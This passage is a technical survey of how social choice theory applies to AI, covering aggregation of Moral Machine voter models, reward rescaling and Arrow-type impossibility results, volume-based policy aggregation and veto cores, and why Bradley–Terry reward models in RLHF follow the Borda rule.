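Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. These preferences almost never change, because the gaps are large compared with the noise, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. The averages, however, rank the options a, b, c. In the profile that the summary model generates, 75% of voters prefer a to b, 63% prefer b to c and 84% prefer a to c, although two of the three actual voters prefer c to a.

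Every anonymous and neutral rule would produce a three-way tie on the real ballots, because the three voters' rankings are symmetrical. In some other mixtures, the rules elect different options. Fioravanti and colleagues give an example that amounts to eleven voters: four rank the options a, b, c; two rank them b, a, c; three rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b. Copeland elects a, which beats both rivals by majority, and Borda elects b. Averaging could elect either, depending on how far apart each voter's scores are.

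The third step loses information about how far apart the voters were because it fits a model to the average of their random scores. With N voters, the average score for an option has a variance of 1/(2N), which shrinks towards zero as voters are added, whether they agree or are deeply divided.

Averaging satisfies some of Arrow's conditions. It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, and if every voter gives x a higher mean score than y, so does the average. Removing an option doesn't change the order of the others. But averaging fails Arrow's independence condition. If voter 1's score for a falls from 23 to 20, the average for a drops to 10 and b takes first place, even though no voter's ranking has changed. Direct comparisons of a and b would hardly reveal the difference, because voter 1 would choose a practically every time in both cases.

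The size of a voter's scores therefore matters a great deal, but the Moral Machine data determine it poorly. When a person answers 14 questions about 23 features, some set of weights usually fits every answer perfectly. Doubling those weights makes the same answers even more probable, so maximum likelihood, the method Noothigattu and colleagues describe, cannot determine their size. The size then depends on when the software stops searching or on an added penalty for large weights, so a voter's influence on the average may be partly an accident of the fitting procedure.

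Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters as a mixture of a few models, which could preserve some of the disagreement. They point out that their theory would then no longer apply, and leave open how to aggregate such a mixture.

### Accuracy tests

To test the learning step, the researchers simulated voters with known weights. With 20 voters, 10 features and five options, the fitted models led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time when they were fitted to 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. With 20 features, the figures were 74.6% and 88.2%. The Moral Machine models have more than 20 features and were fitted to fewer than 30 comparisons per voter.

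Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of this noise to cancel out across voters. Their simulations partly support this, since doubling the number of voters to 40 raised the first figure to 89.3%. The models can also share information. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assumed that individual weights vary around a group norm, and estimated the norm and the individual weights together. They fitted models to people's first eight Moral Machine answers and predicted the other five. Adding more respondents improved their predictions, but didn't improve the predictions of models fitted separately to each person. A drawback of the shared approach is that it pulls the estimated weights of a person with unusual views and few answers toward the group norm.

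Errors that all the models share don't cancel. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared simple additive models with a neural network on about 15 million Moral Machine decisions. The additive models predicted better with little data, but the neural network overtook them with enough data, which suggested that the additive models were missing systematic effects. Adding features for differences between the two groups of characters, such as age or sex, closed much of the gap. These features describe a pair of outcomes, so a model that scores each outcome separately, as the 2017 voter models do, cannot include them.

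Separate tests measured how much accuracy the averaging step loses. For the simulated voters, the summary model picked the full population's Borda winner in up to 93.9% of cases. Noothigattu and colleagues were surprised by how small the loss was, but they had drawn all the voters' weights from one bell curve. In a large population of that kind, the majority agrees with the average voter on any pair of options. A population split into two camps would have been a harder test.

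The test on the 1.3 million Moral Machine models is more informative, because their weights did not have to follow a bell curve. The researchers repeatedly picked a voter model at random and drew a ranking from it, then applied the Borda rule to the collected rankings. Across 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure agreement with the fitted models rather than with the people behind them, since, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what the actual voters would have decided together.

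### What happens to minorities

With two options the Borda winner is simply the majority's choice, so the summary model sided with the majority of voter models in 98.2% of the two-option cases. Whether this is a success depends on how often a minority ought to prevail. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the question in a simplified population of two groups, each with identical members. They gave all weight vectors the same length and looked only at the cases in which the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α and the angle between the two groups' weights is φ, the share of disputes that the minority wins is

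$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right).$$

A minority of 30% falls further short of its proportional share of wins as the groups differ more. At an angle of 60°, the groups disagree on a third of randomly drawn pairs, and the minority wins 28% of these disputes. At 90°, they disagree on half of the pairs and the minority wins 26%. At 150°, they disagree on five pairs in six and the minority wins only 13%.

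This is still better for the minority than a separate majority vote on each case, in which it would lose every dispute. "Tyranny of the majority" therefore describes the averaging of honest answers only loosely. It fits better when the groups can choose which weights to report. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can then always make the average equal its own true weights by exaggerating its differences from the minority. In some cases the two groups would keep adjusting their reports forever, but if they reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since the website was originally built to study moral judgments, but voters who knew that their answers would affect how real cars behave might do so.

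Feffer and colleagues also considered alternatives to averaging. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person gives the minority exactly its proportional share and no reason to lie, but it leaves a serious decision to chance.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* addresses this criticism by keeping the voter models separate and sharing out influence over a series of decisions. One of its rules, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter the same budget of virtual money and every decision the same price. The supporters of the winning option split its price, so each win leaves them with less to spend on later decisions. If a group makes up 30% of the voters and its members all approve of some option in every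 round, the rule guarantees that at least one member will approve of about 30% of the decisions or more.

The researchers tried this rule and four others on 197 country models, in 100 rounds with 100 options each. They chose options that would cause disagreement, because the countries' preferences over randomly drawn options were usually very similar. All five rules spread satisfaction much more equally across countries than choosing the option with the most votes in each round. The researchers also trained a single model on pooled answers, 100 from each country. In 84% of rounds, it chose the option with the most votes. This model is closer to the reward models that developers train on pooled comparisons for language models than to the 2017 method, which averages separately fitted models.

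Under proportional rules, two identical crashes of a self-driving car could end differently, because the voters who lost the first have more budget left for the second. Such turn-taking is normal when a department hires staff or a charity distributes food, but it would be hard to explain to the victims of a crash. Turn-taking also works best when everyone votes in every round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses learned models to predict which options absent voters would approve, based on their past approvals.

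A minority could also have a veto instead of a turn. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose a rule under which a group making up 10% of voters can block any option that all its members disapprove of and rank in their bottom 10%. They tested it on 137 voter models learned from Moral Machine data, using 60 sets of 100 randomly sampled policies. Accepting every policy that at least half the voters approved never let through one that such a group could have blocked. This result depends partly on how the researchers generated the approvals, because the Moral Machine website had only asked for comparisons. In each of the 60 sets, at least one policy had the approval of all 137 models. In 60 similar tests with models of people's priorities for allocating kidneys, the same majority rule let through a policy that such a group could have blocked in 37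 tests.

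## Agents with separate reward functions choosing one policy

The size of the scores in the self-driving car's voter models depended partly on arbitrary details of how the models were fitted. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so a group might avoid it by adding up its members' rewards and picking the action with the highest total. Developers already commonly use a weighted sum when they train a language model on several rewards at once, according to *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025).

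But an agent's behaviour reveals its rewards only up to an arbitrary scale and zero point. An agent that doubles all its rewards, or adds 7 to each, still prefers the same actions. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, can't tell these versions apart however much data they collect. Suppose two agents must settle on one of three actions:

| | a | b | c |
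|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Sum with agent 2's rewards doubled | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Sum with each agent's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1 |

Doubling agent 2's rewards reverses the collective ranking, although agent 2 would behave exactly as before.

The zero point doesn't affect a sum, because a constant adds the same amount to every action. It does affect rules that favour the worse-off agent. Maximising the smaller of the two rewards selects b, and so does maximising their product. If agent 2's rewards all rise by 7, both rules select a. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) treats such rules as one family, the generalised p-mean:

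$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 1, the power mean of the agents' rewards is their ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks options by the product of the rewards. As p falls without limit, it approaches the smallest reward. The designer can use p to set how much priority worse-off agents get, but someone must first decide when two agents are equally well off.

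Rescaling every agent's rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes both arbitrary choices, and b then wins narrowly. But rescaling violates independence. If agent 2's reward for c rose from 7 to 10, its rescaled reward for b would fall from 0.43 to 0.3, and a would overtake b even though neither agent had changed its rewards for a or b.

### Data sources as voters

Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proved that no cleverer formula avoids the problem. The voters in this theorem are sources of training data, such as hospitals, demographic groups or mobile phones. The options are hypotheses, meaning the candidate models that training could produce, and each source scores a hypothesis by its risk, the average error it makes on that source's data. A learning algorithm picks the best hypotheses from any set of candidates. Muandet requires its choices to be internally consistent,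 which rules out choosing f from the pair f and g but g from the trio f, g and h. Choices that meet this requirement always follow a complete and transitive ranking. There are four further conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if f has a lower risk than g in every source, the algorithm chooses f over g.
- Independence of irrelevant hypotheses: the choice from a set depends only on how the sources rank the hypotheses in that set.
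- Invariance restriction: multiplying a source's risks by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference, even if each source gets a different number and constant.
- Collective intelligence: there is no single source whose strict preference always decides.

No algorithm satisfies all of these conditions. Without the last one, any algorithm that satisfies the rest minimises the risk in one source and ignores the other sources, except perhaps to break ties.

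The proof first shows that the algorithm's choice can depend only on how each source ranks the hypotheses, not on the sizes of the risks. Suppose a source's risks for f and g are 0.1 and 0.3 in one profile, and 0.2 and 0.9 in another. Multiplying the second pair by 2/7 and adding 3/70 gives the first pair. Such a conversion exists for every source that ranks f and g the same way in both profiles. By invariance, these conversions can't change the algorithm's choice, and by independence, the other hypotheses can't affect how it ranks f and g. So if every source ranks f and g the same way in both profiles, the algorithm must too. Arrow's argument then takes a group of sources that settles every comparison and shrinks it step by step until a single source is left.

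Muandet's independence condition is stricter than the proof needs. It allows the choice to depend only on the sources' rankings of hypotheses, so it already implies invariance. A designer who wants to use the size of the risks must therefore relax both conditions, for example by letting the choice between f and g depend on the sources' actual risks for those two hypotheses.

Muandet states the theorem for three or more sources and remarks that it doesn't hold for two. But Arrow's theorem needs only two individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes. Muandet's theorem also seems to hold for two sources, such as two hospitals, if there are three or more hypotheses. The proof uses the requirement of three sources when splitting a group of sources into two parts, but a group of two can also be split.

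### Which condition to give up

Muandet considers giving up each condition except the last. Without internal consistency, adding a candidate could change the choice among the existing ones, which would make model selection extremely hard. Restricting the possible risk profiles means assuming that the sources share some structure, such as a causal relationship that holds in all of them. Researchers often assume this, but it is difficult to test. Giving up Pareto optimality could mean choosing a model that is worse for everyone, and giving up independence lets information about hypotheses that are not under consideration affect the choice.

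The remaining option is to compare sources, but Muandet thinks the main obstacle is that there is no basis for doing so. One such comparison is whether a new COVID-19 diagnosis system would help Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore as much as Siriraj Hospital in Thailand. If such comparisons can be made, the algorithm can use more than rankings.

The problem sometimes does have an answer, so the paper's title overstates its theorem. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on the phones or in the hospitals where they are held, usually by minimising a weighted sum of the local errors. Such a sum is internally consistent, satisfies Pareto optimality and gives every source some influence. It fails invariance, but if the errors are counts of misdiagnosed patients, the hospitals already share a unit, and invariance would make the algorithm discard useful information. Rewards inferred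 from behaviour are harder to combine because behaviour provides no common unit.

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, use a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers to set out exactly how much comparability a sum needs. The theorem uses the weaker, numerical form of independence and assumes that agents share a unit but each has its own zero point. A rule's ranking must therefore stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by the same number or when one agent's rewards all shift by a constant. Ranking options by their total reward is the only rule that meets this requirement along with unrestricted domain, a complete and transitive result, independence, unanimity and equal treatment of agents. *Welfarist Control Design* summarises John Harsanyi's different argument for a weighted sum, which assumes that individuals and society all maximise expected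 utility and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Comparisons between people are then implicit in the weights. Neither theorem provides a way to find the unit or the weights.

Kulkarni and Neth also found that unanimity means something different in sequential decisions. Every member of a group may prefer x to y today, but if y leads to much better options later, a policy that maximises the long-run total will often choose y. This policy violates unanimity about single actions but still respects unanimity about whole policies, which is a reason to have agents vote on policies instead of voting at each step.

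### Policies as points in a polytope

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) developed a way for agents to vote on a policy without comparing their rewards. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. The agents share all of these, but each has its own reward function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

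There are far too many policies in practice for each agent to rank them all, although in principle the group could then apply any ordinary voting rule to the rankings. An environment with 243 states and six actions, the size Alamdari and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 10<sup>189</sup> policies even if randomised policies are excluded.

They therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the long-run share of time that it spends in state s taking action a. These shares can't be negative, they add up to one, and the process must enter each state as often as it leaves it. All of these constraints are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many dimensions. Each point corresponds to a policy, whose probability of taking action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. Agent i's average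 reward under policy π, called its return, is

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a).$$

Because an agent's return is linear over the polytope, the policies that give the agent the same return form a flat slice through it, and slices for different returns are parallel. A single direction through the polytope is therefore enough to describe how an agent ranks infinitely many policies. Changing the scale or zero point of the rewards does not change this direction.

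An agent's slice through a policy divides the polytope into policies the agent likes less and policies it likes more. The share of the volume on the worse side, which replaces the policy's position on a ballot, is the probability that the agent prefers the policy to one drawn uniformly at random from the polytope.

The two agents with three actions make a small example. There is only one state, so a policy is just a set of probabilities for a, b and c, and the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. The shares of its area that each agent ranks below four policies are:

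| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% |
| Always b | 60% | 43% |
| Always c | 0% | 100% |
| b 92% of the time, c 8% | 51% | 51% |

### Four rules based on volume

The Borda rule adds up the agents' shares and picks the policy with the highest total. In the example, that policy always chooses b, since no mixture has a higher total. Nobody knows how hard the Borda winner is to compute in general. Alamdari and colleagues suspect the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. However, they were able to approximate the winner in practice.

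Under approval voting, an agent approves a policy if it ranks at least a share α of the volume below it, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 50%, both agents approve the mixture in the last row of the table. At α = 90%, no policy gets both agents' approval. If α is no higher than 1/e, or about 37%, some policy always gets everyone's approval, and finding one is easy given good volume estimates. Above 87.5%, finding the winner is NP-hard. At 100%, the rule becomes plurality, because agents approve only policies that are optimal for them, and even approximating the best result is hard. Alamdari and colleagues proved this with an environment in which agents are the nodes of a network and states are its links. In each state, the policy can fully satisfy only one of the two agents at the ends of the link. The largest group that one policy can satisfy is therefore the largest set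 of nodes with no links between them, which is known to be hard to find.

Quantile fairness looks after the agent that ranks the chosen policy lowest. A policy is q-quantile fair if every agent ranks at least a share q of the volume below it. The 37% guarantee comes from a 1960 result by Branko Grünbaum: any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Since every agent's slice is a flat cut, the policy at the centre of mass is at least 1/e-quantile fair for any number of agents. With ℓ state–action pairs, the exact guarantee is

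$$q = \left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1},$$

which is 44% for the triangle. It can't be improved in general, because one state, ℓ actions and ℓ agents who each reward a different action make the limit exact.

The centre of mass does not depend on the agents' preferences, so the practical algorithm searches for the highest achievable q. For each q it tries, a linear program checks whether any policy lies on the right side of every agent's slice. In the example, it finds the 92–8 mixture. A q-quantile fair policy also earns at least a share q of the highest possible Borda score, because each agent contributes at least q to the score and can contribute at most 1.

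The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, protects groups as well as individuals. A coalition with 30% of the agents can veto 30% of the options. More precisely, a coalition S of the n agents blocks a policy if all its members prefer to it some set of policies that makes up at least

$$1 - \frac{|S|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

of the volume, where ε is a small tolerance. The core contains every policy that no coalition blocks. In the example each agent can veto half the triangle, so agent 2 blocks the Borda winner, to which it prefers 57% of all policies. With a tiny tolerance, the core contains only mixtures that choose b between about 91% and 94% of the time and c otherwise.

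The core is never empty, and a procedure can find a policy in it. The agents take turns cutting off the part of the remaining polytope that they like least, each removing slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. The procedure then picks the policy with the highest total return from what is left. This guarantees that no other policy is better for one agent and at least as good for the rest. The result can depend on the order of turns, so the procedure doesn't satisfy anonymity, although the definition of the core does. In the example, the policy chooses b about 91% of the time if agent 1 cuts first and 94% if agent 2 does.

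### The price of counting by volume

All four rules avoid Arrow's theorem by dropping independence, since an agent's share for a policy depends on how it ranks the whole polytope. The agents' rankings also have to be linear, but that restriction alone would not avoid the theorem, because with a single state, rewards can put three actions in any order, including the orders that produce a Condorcet cycle.

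Dropping independence makes the result depend on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose the designer of the three-action example lists a twice, as two buttons with the same effect. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron with more of its volume near a. Agent 1 now ranks only 36% of the volume below always choosing b, while agent 2 ranks 67% below it. The fairest policy by the quantile measure changes from mixing b with a little c to choosing b 81% of the time and a 19% of the time, even though the agents' rewards and the outcomes they can reach are the same as before. The volume rules replace each agent's arbitrary scale with one shared measure, but that measure can also be arbitrary.

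*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how a uniform measure can mislead. The options are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Of 100 voters, 99 like only 0 and one likes only 1. Single points have no volume, so the Borda rule may ignore the only two options anyone likes, and the voters may end up vetoing both. Chooi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to options that voters value more. But if the weights come from the voters' utilities, this reintroduces the comparisons between agents that using volume was supposed to avoid.

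### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on an inspection problem with five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. The policy could send an inspector to at most one warehouse at a time, and the inspection returned that warehouse to normal. Each agent lost reward when an incident happened at certain warehouses without an inspector there. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents. They estimated the volumes from 500,000 random policies.

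They then rescaled the agents' returns to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the Gini index and Nash welfare, averaging each over ten random environments. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better, while Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 agents with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
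|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off agent | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

One agent's preferences had almost no influence under the sum, and nearly all the agents' preferences had none under plurality, which is not in the table. Borda did well on both measures, although its definition does not require fairness.

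The experiment shows that arbitrary scales can ruin a sum, but the set-up favours the volume rules. The random factors were noise by design, and if they had represented how much each agent stood to lose, ignoring them would have discarded important information. The researchers also applied the first two rules only to the unscaled rewards. Rescaling each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1 before adding them would also have removed the random factors, without any volume calculations, and would have made a fairer comparison.

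Each rule took less than ten minutes to run, after up to two hours of sampling. Alamdari and colleagues say that environments with more than thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms.

### Veto rights over an endless supply of texts

Chooi and colleagues applied the veto core to written statements, where the number of options is practically infinite. They measure the size of a set of statements by the probability that a language model, or another chosen source, would produce one of them. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insults.

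Their algorithm samples a batch of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes that voter's least favourite until one statement remains. The number of samples depends on the tolerance ε but not on the size of the population. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many deletions. Identifying an acceptable statement takes roughly 1/ε² samples, far more than the roughly 1/ε needed to generate one. Chooi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

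Much smaller samples were enough in their experiments. For each of six political topics, they had GPT-5 mini write 100 statements and rank them as 100 different personas would, then ran the voting rules on only 20 statements and 20 voters. They scored each winner by the smallest tolerance at which no coalition of the full 100 could block it. On abortion, a version of the veto procedure in which voters act simultaneously averaged 0.0008, Borda averaged 0.0075, and the Schulze rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, averaged 0.0108. Plurality averaged 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609).

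Language models that wrote their own compromise statements usually did well with the mixed population, but did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a model given only the topic averaged 0.28, and one also given descriptions of the 20 voters averaged 0.11, compared with 0.0013 for the veto procedure. All the voters were simulated, so these figures are better evidence about the rules than about what real people would accept.

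Finding one acceptable option is easier than describing them all. Dong and colleagues, whose blocking rule for Moral Machine policies builds on the same idea, list as an open problem how to compute the entire veto core when there are infinitely many options. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the veto core from single choices to collective rankings. GPT-6.1 Sol generated many of the paper's proofs.

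### Fair shares without a common unit

A group can also use numerical rewards without a common unit if each agent's scale has a meaningful zero. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat writing as a Markov decision process in which each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Each agent is a language model that represents one person's opinion, and its utility for a statement is the probability that it would write that statement. The method seeks the probability distribution over statements that maximises the product of the agents' expected utilities. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive constant scales every product equally, so the best distribution stays the same. Adding a constant could change the best distribution, so the method needs a fixed zero point, which here is a probability of zero.

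The resulting distribution is in what economists call the ex-ante core. This means, for example, that a coalition with 30% of the agents, if it controlled 30% of the probability, couldn't use it to make one member better off without making another member worse off. In a test with artificial agents and 81 possible statements, coalitions could block the single statement with the highest total utility, and blocking it became easier as the agents' preferences became sharper. They could never block the distribution that maximised the product.

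The guarantee covers the models' probabilities, which are only a rough guide to what people think. Blair and Larson compared such probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to five statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model received more of each person's written opinion, but stayed fairly low even when the model received all of it. For long texts, the method also has to limit which statements it considers, and the guarantee then covers only the statements it considers.

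Another approach gives agents fair shares of the decisions instead of the rewards. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies agents who repeatedly choose one option together and learn its rewards as they go. It defines a procedural core, the set of policies under which no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to improve its members' representation in the decisions. Maximising the product of the agents' rewards can produce a policy outside this core, so a group can pass Blair and Larson's test for dividing rewards and still give some members too little say.

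## One reward model fitted to many conflicting judges

The volume rules and veto procedures keep every agent's preferences separate until the vote. Developers of language models usually merge their judges' preferences much earlier, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A judge, either a person or another model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer pools many such choices and fits a reward model to them, normally a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the score r(y) of each response y. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

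For a single prompt, the ideal result of this last step has a simple formula:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π<sub>base</sub>(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that when β is large, even a small gap in scores shifts a lot of probability to the higher-scoring response. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.3, the higher-scoring one gets 57% of their combined probability at β = 1 and 95% at β = 10.

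The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all judges share one set of scores and deviate from it only by chance. If they disagree about what a good response is, the fit treats their disagreement as noise and still produces a single ranking, so the developer is running a vote, perhaps unintentionally.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

This vote follows the Borda rule if the developer has unlimited comparisons and each response can have any score, regardless of the others. To see why, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of judges who prefer y to z, and let the developer draw both responses in each comparison from the same distribution D. The fit then minimises

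$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big], \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Now change the score of one response y slightly. In its comparisons with z, the judges who chose y contribute −P(y ≻ z)(1 − σ) to the derivative, and the judges who chose z contribute (1 − P(y ≻ z))σ, where σ is the model's predicted chance that y wins. The two terms add up to σ − P(y ≻ z). At the minimum, the average of this difference over all z must be zero:

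$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The left side is how often y beats a randomly drawn response, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), the same for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the ranking still follows the Borda rule with the penalty on large scores that developers often add.

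For example, three of the five agents from the first section rank the options a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Against a random rival, a wins 60% of the time, b wins 70% and c wins 20%. The Bradley–Terry fit assigns scores of 0 to a, 0.31 to b and −1.24 to c. It predicts that b would beat a in 58% of comparisons, although 60% of the agents prefer a. More data wouldn't correct this, because the fit already uses the exact win rates.

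With free scores, the fit satisfies unanimity, meaning that if every judge prefers x to y, x gets the higher score. Any judge who prefers y to some z also prefers x to z, so x wins at least as often as y against every other response, and it also beats y. Like the Borda rule, the fit favours responses that most judges find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Critics of the Borda rule object that this rewards blandness.

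Many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Every P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, and the left side of the equation becomes the share of majority contests that y wins, which is its Copeland score. For the five agents, a now comes first because it beats both rivals. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, the labels contain no disagreement and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so the scores stay finite only because the developer penalises large ones or stops training. This method also discards the size of each majority, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

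### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score is an average over the responses it is compared with, so it depends on which responses the developer samples. Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many slightly different wordings. Voting theorists call such near-identical options clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change the outcome.

Under the Borda rule, adding a near-duplicate response can change the winner. Suppose five judges rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Then a wins with 10 points, ahead of b with 9 and c with 2. If we add a paraphrase of c that every judge ranks right next to c, b wins with 16 points to 15 for a. Every judge still ranks a and b in the same order, but the two who prefer b now rank one more response between b and a.

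Procaccia and colleagues adapt the condition to reward models, where duplicates are rarely exact. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance, adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and changes no existing score by more than the tolerance. The standard fit fails this condition even when the data contain the exact win rates.

Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space of features, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. In their example, the space is a square and the responses are three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response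 reduces the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-copy and its original share the rest. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that judges value similar responses similarly. In the example of the seven judges, a would stay in first place if c and its paraphrase shared c's original weight.

The researchers also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three types of judge who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest with the original descriptions, but art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted model's scores hardly changed.

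Procaccia and colleagues designed this case to expose the problem, and say it doesn't show how often clones matter in practice. Their theorem also needs many comparisons of each pair, whereas in real datasets a response often appears in only one comparison. The weights also depend on the choice of features and distance measure. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. The volume rules for policies had a similar weakness, since their results depended on how the designer described the actions.

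### A response that every judge prefers can score lower

A usable reward model has to score responses that no judge has seen, so it can't score each response independently and instead combines features of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, called linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response has a fixed list of features x, such as the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a text. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·x, and the developer fits only the weights θ. Each judge also ranks the responses by a weighted sum of the features, using its own weights.

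This restricts the rankings that the reward model can produce. If three responses are described by a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the reward can only rise or fall with that feature, so the model can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

Ge and colleagues test the familiar unanimity condition and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to produce a ranking if it is available and agrees with the majority on every pair. They prove that a linear reward can violate both conditions under any loss function that is convex, never decreases as the error grows, and rewards the model for getting a comparison right. This includes the Bradley–Terry loss and most of the usual alternatives.

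The counterexample has three responses a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. The proof doesn't specify some of the distances, but the following numbers are enough for Bradley–Terry. Two judges each give the two features weights of 1 and 3, and the third gives them weights of −1 and 0.

| Response | Features | Value to judges 1 and 2 | Value to judge 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
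| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.46 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three judges prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c above c′. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, since judges 1 and 2 agree on a complete ranking that a linear reward could reproduce. (The published proof gives the majority the weights 1 and 1, which would put c′ below c. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains a wrong value that is easy to correct.)

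The failure comes from the other 14 pairs, on which the judges split two to one. Since a beats b, b beats c and a beats c at the same rate, the best fit spaces the three roughly evenly. Only the first feature spaces them evenly, so the fit gives it most of the weight (0.42, against 0.09 for the second). Because c′ is slightly worse than c on that feature, the fit ranks c′ below c. The judges' unanimous preference for c′ pulls the weights the other way, but c and c′ have such similar features that getting this pair wrong adds very little to the loss.

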